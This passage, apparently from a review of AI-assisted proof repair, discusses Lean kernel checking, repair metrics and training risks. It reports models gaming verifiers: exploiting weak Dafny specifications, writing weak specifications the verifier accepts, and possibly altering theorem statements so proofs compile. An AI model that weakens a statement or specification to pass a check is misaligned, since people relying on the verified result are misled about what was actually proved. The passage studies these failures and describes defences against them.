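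The false proof had also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But de Moura reports that when an OpenAI researcher used AI to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, nanoda caught every one the search found. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command checks a project with all of them (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). For everyday repair, altered theorem statements are probably the greater risk, because a model can change a statement without finding a bug.

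### Scores, interfaces and training

A repair score that counts only compilation can be too high, and may be inflated more for some methods than for others. In the CAPRI test, such a score would have favoured the workflows that gave the model the most freedom. The same caution applies to maintenance, where a theorem may legitimately change. In Lean Pool's upgrades, for example, the old and new statements have not been verified as equivalent.

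Simpler languages and closer integration have an advantage here. A model that can only add operations below a fixed goal, as in AoA's tree, or propose tactics for it, as in the seL4 search, should be unable to weaken the theorem. Planners still have to invent and revise their own lemmas, but this is less dangerous because, as long as the main theorem stays fixed, its proof will fail if a lemma is too weak.

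A model trained on corrections and rewarded only for compiling code may learn to make improper edits. This is an inference from studies of models that write programs and specifications, not from proof repair. Tan trained models to write verified programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The average reward for passing the verifier rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, training with repeated feedback raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model that had to write specifications learned to produce weak ones that the verifier would easily accept.

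*SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for trivial specifications, changes to the program or added `assume` statements, which make the verifier accept a claim without proof. Similarly, a repair model could get no reward if it changes the theorem or its definitions. The same check could screen collections of corrected proofs, so that a model never trains on a "correction" that only changed the statement to be proved.
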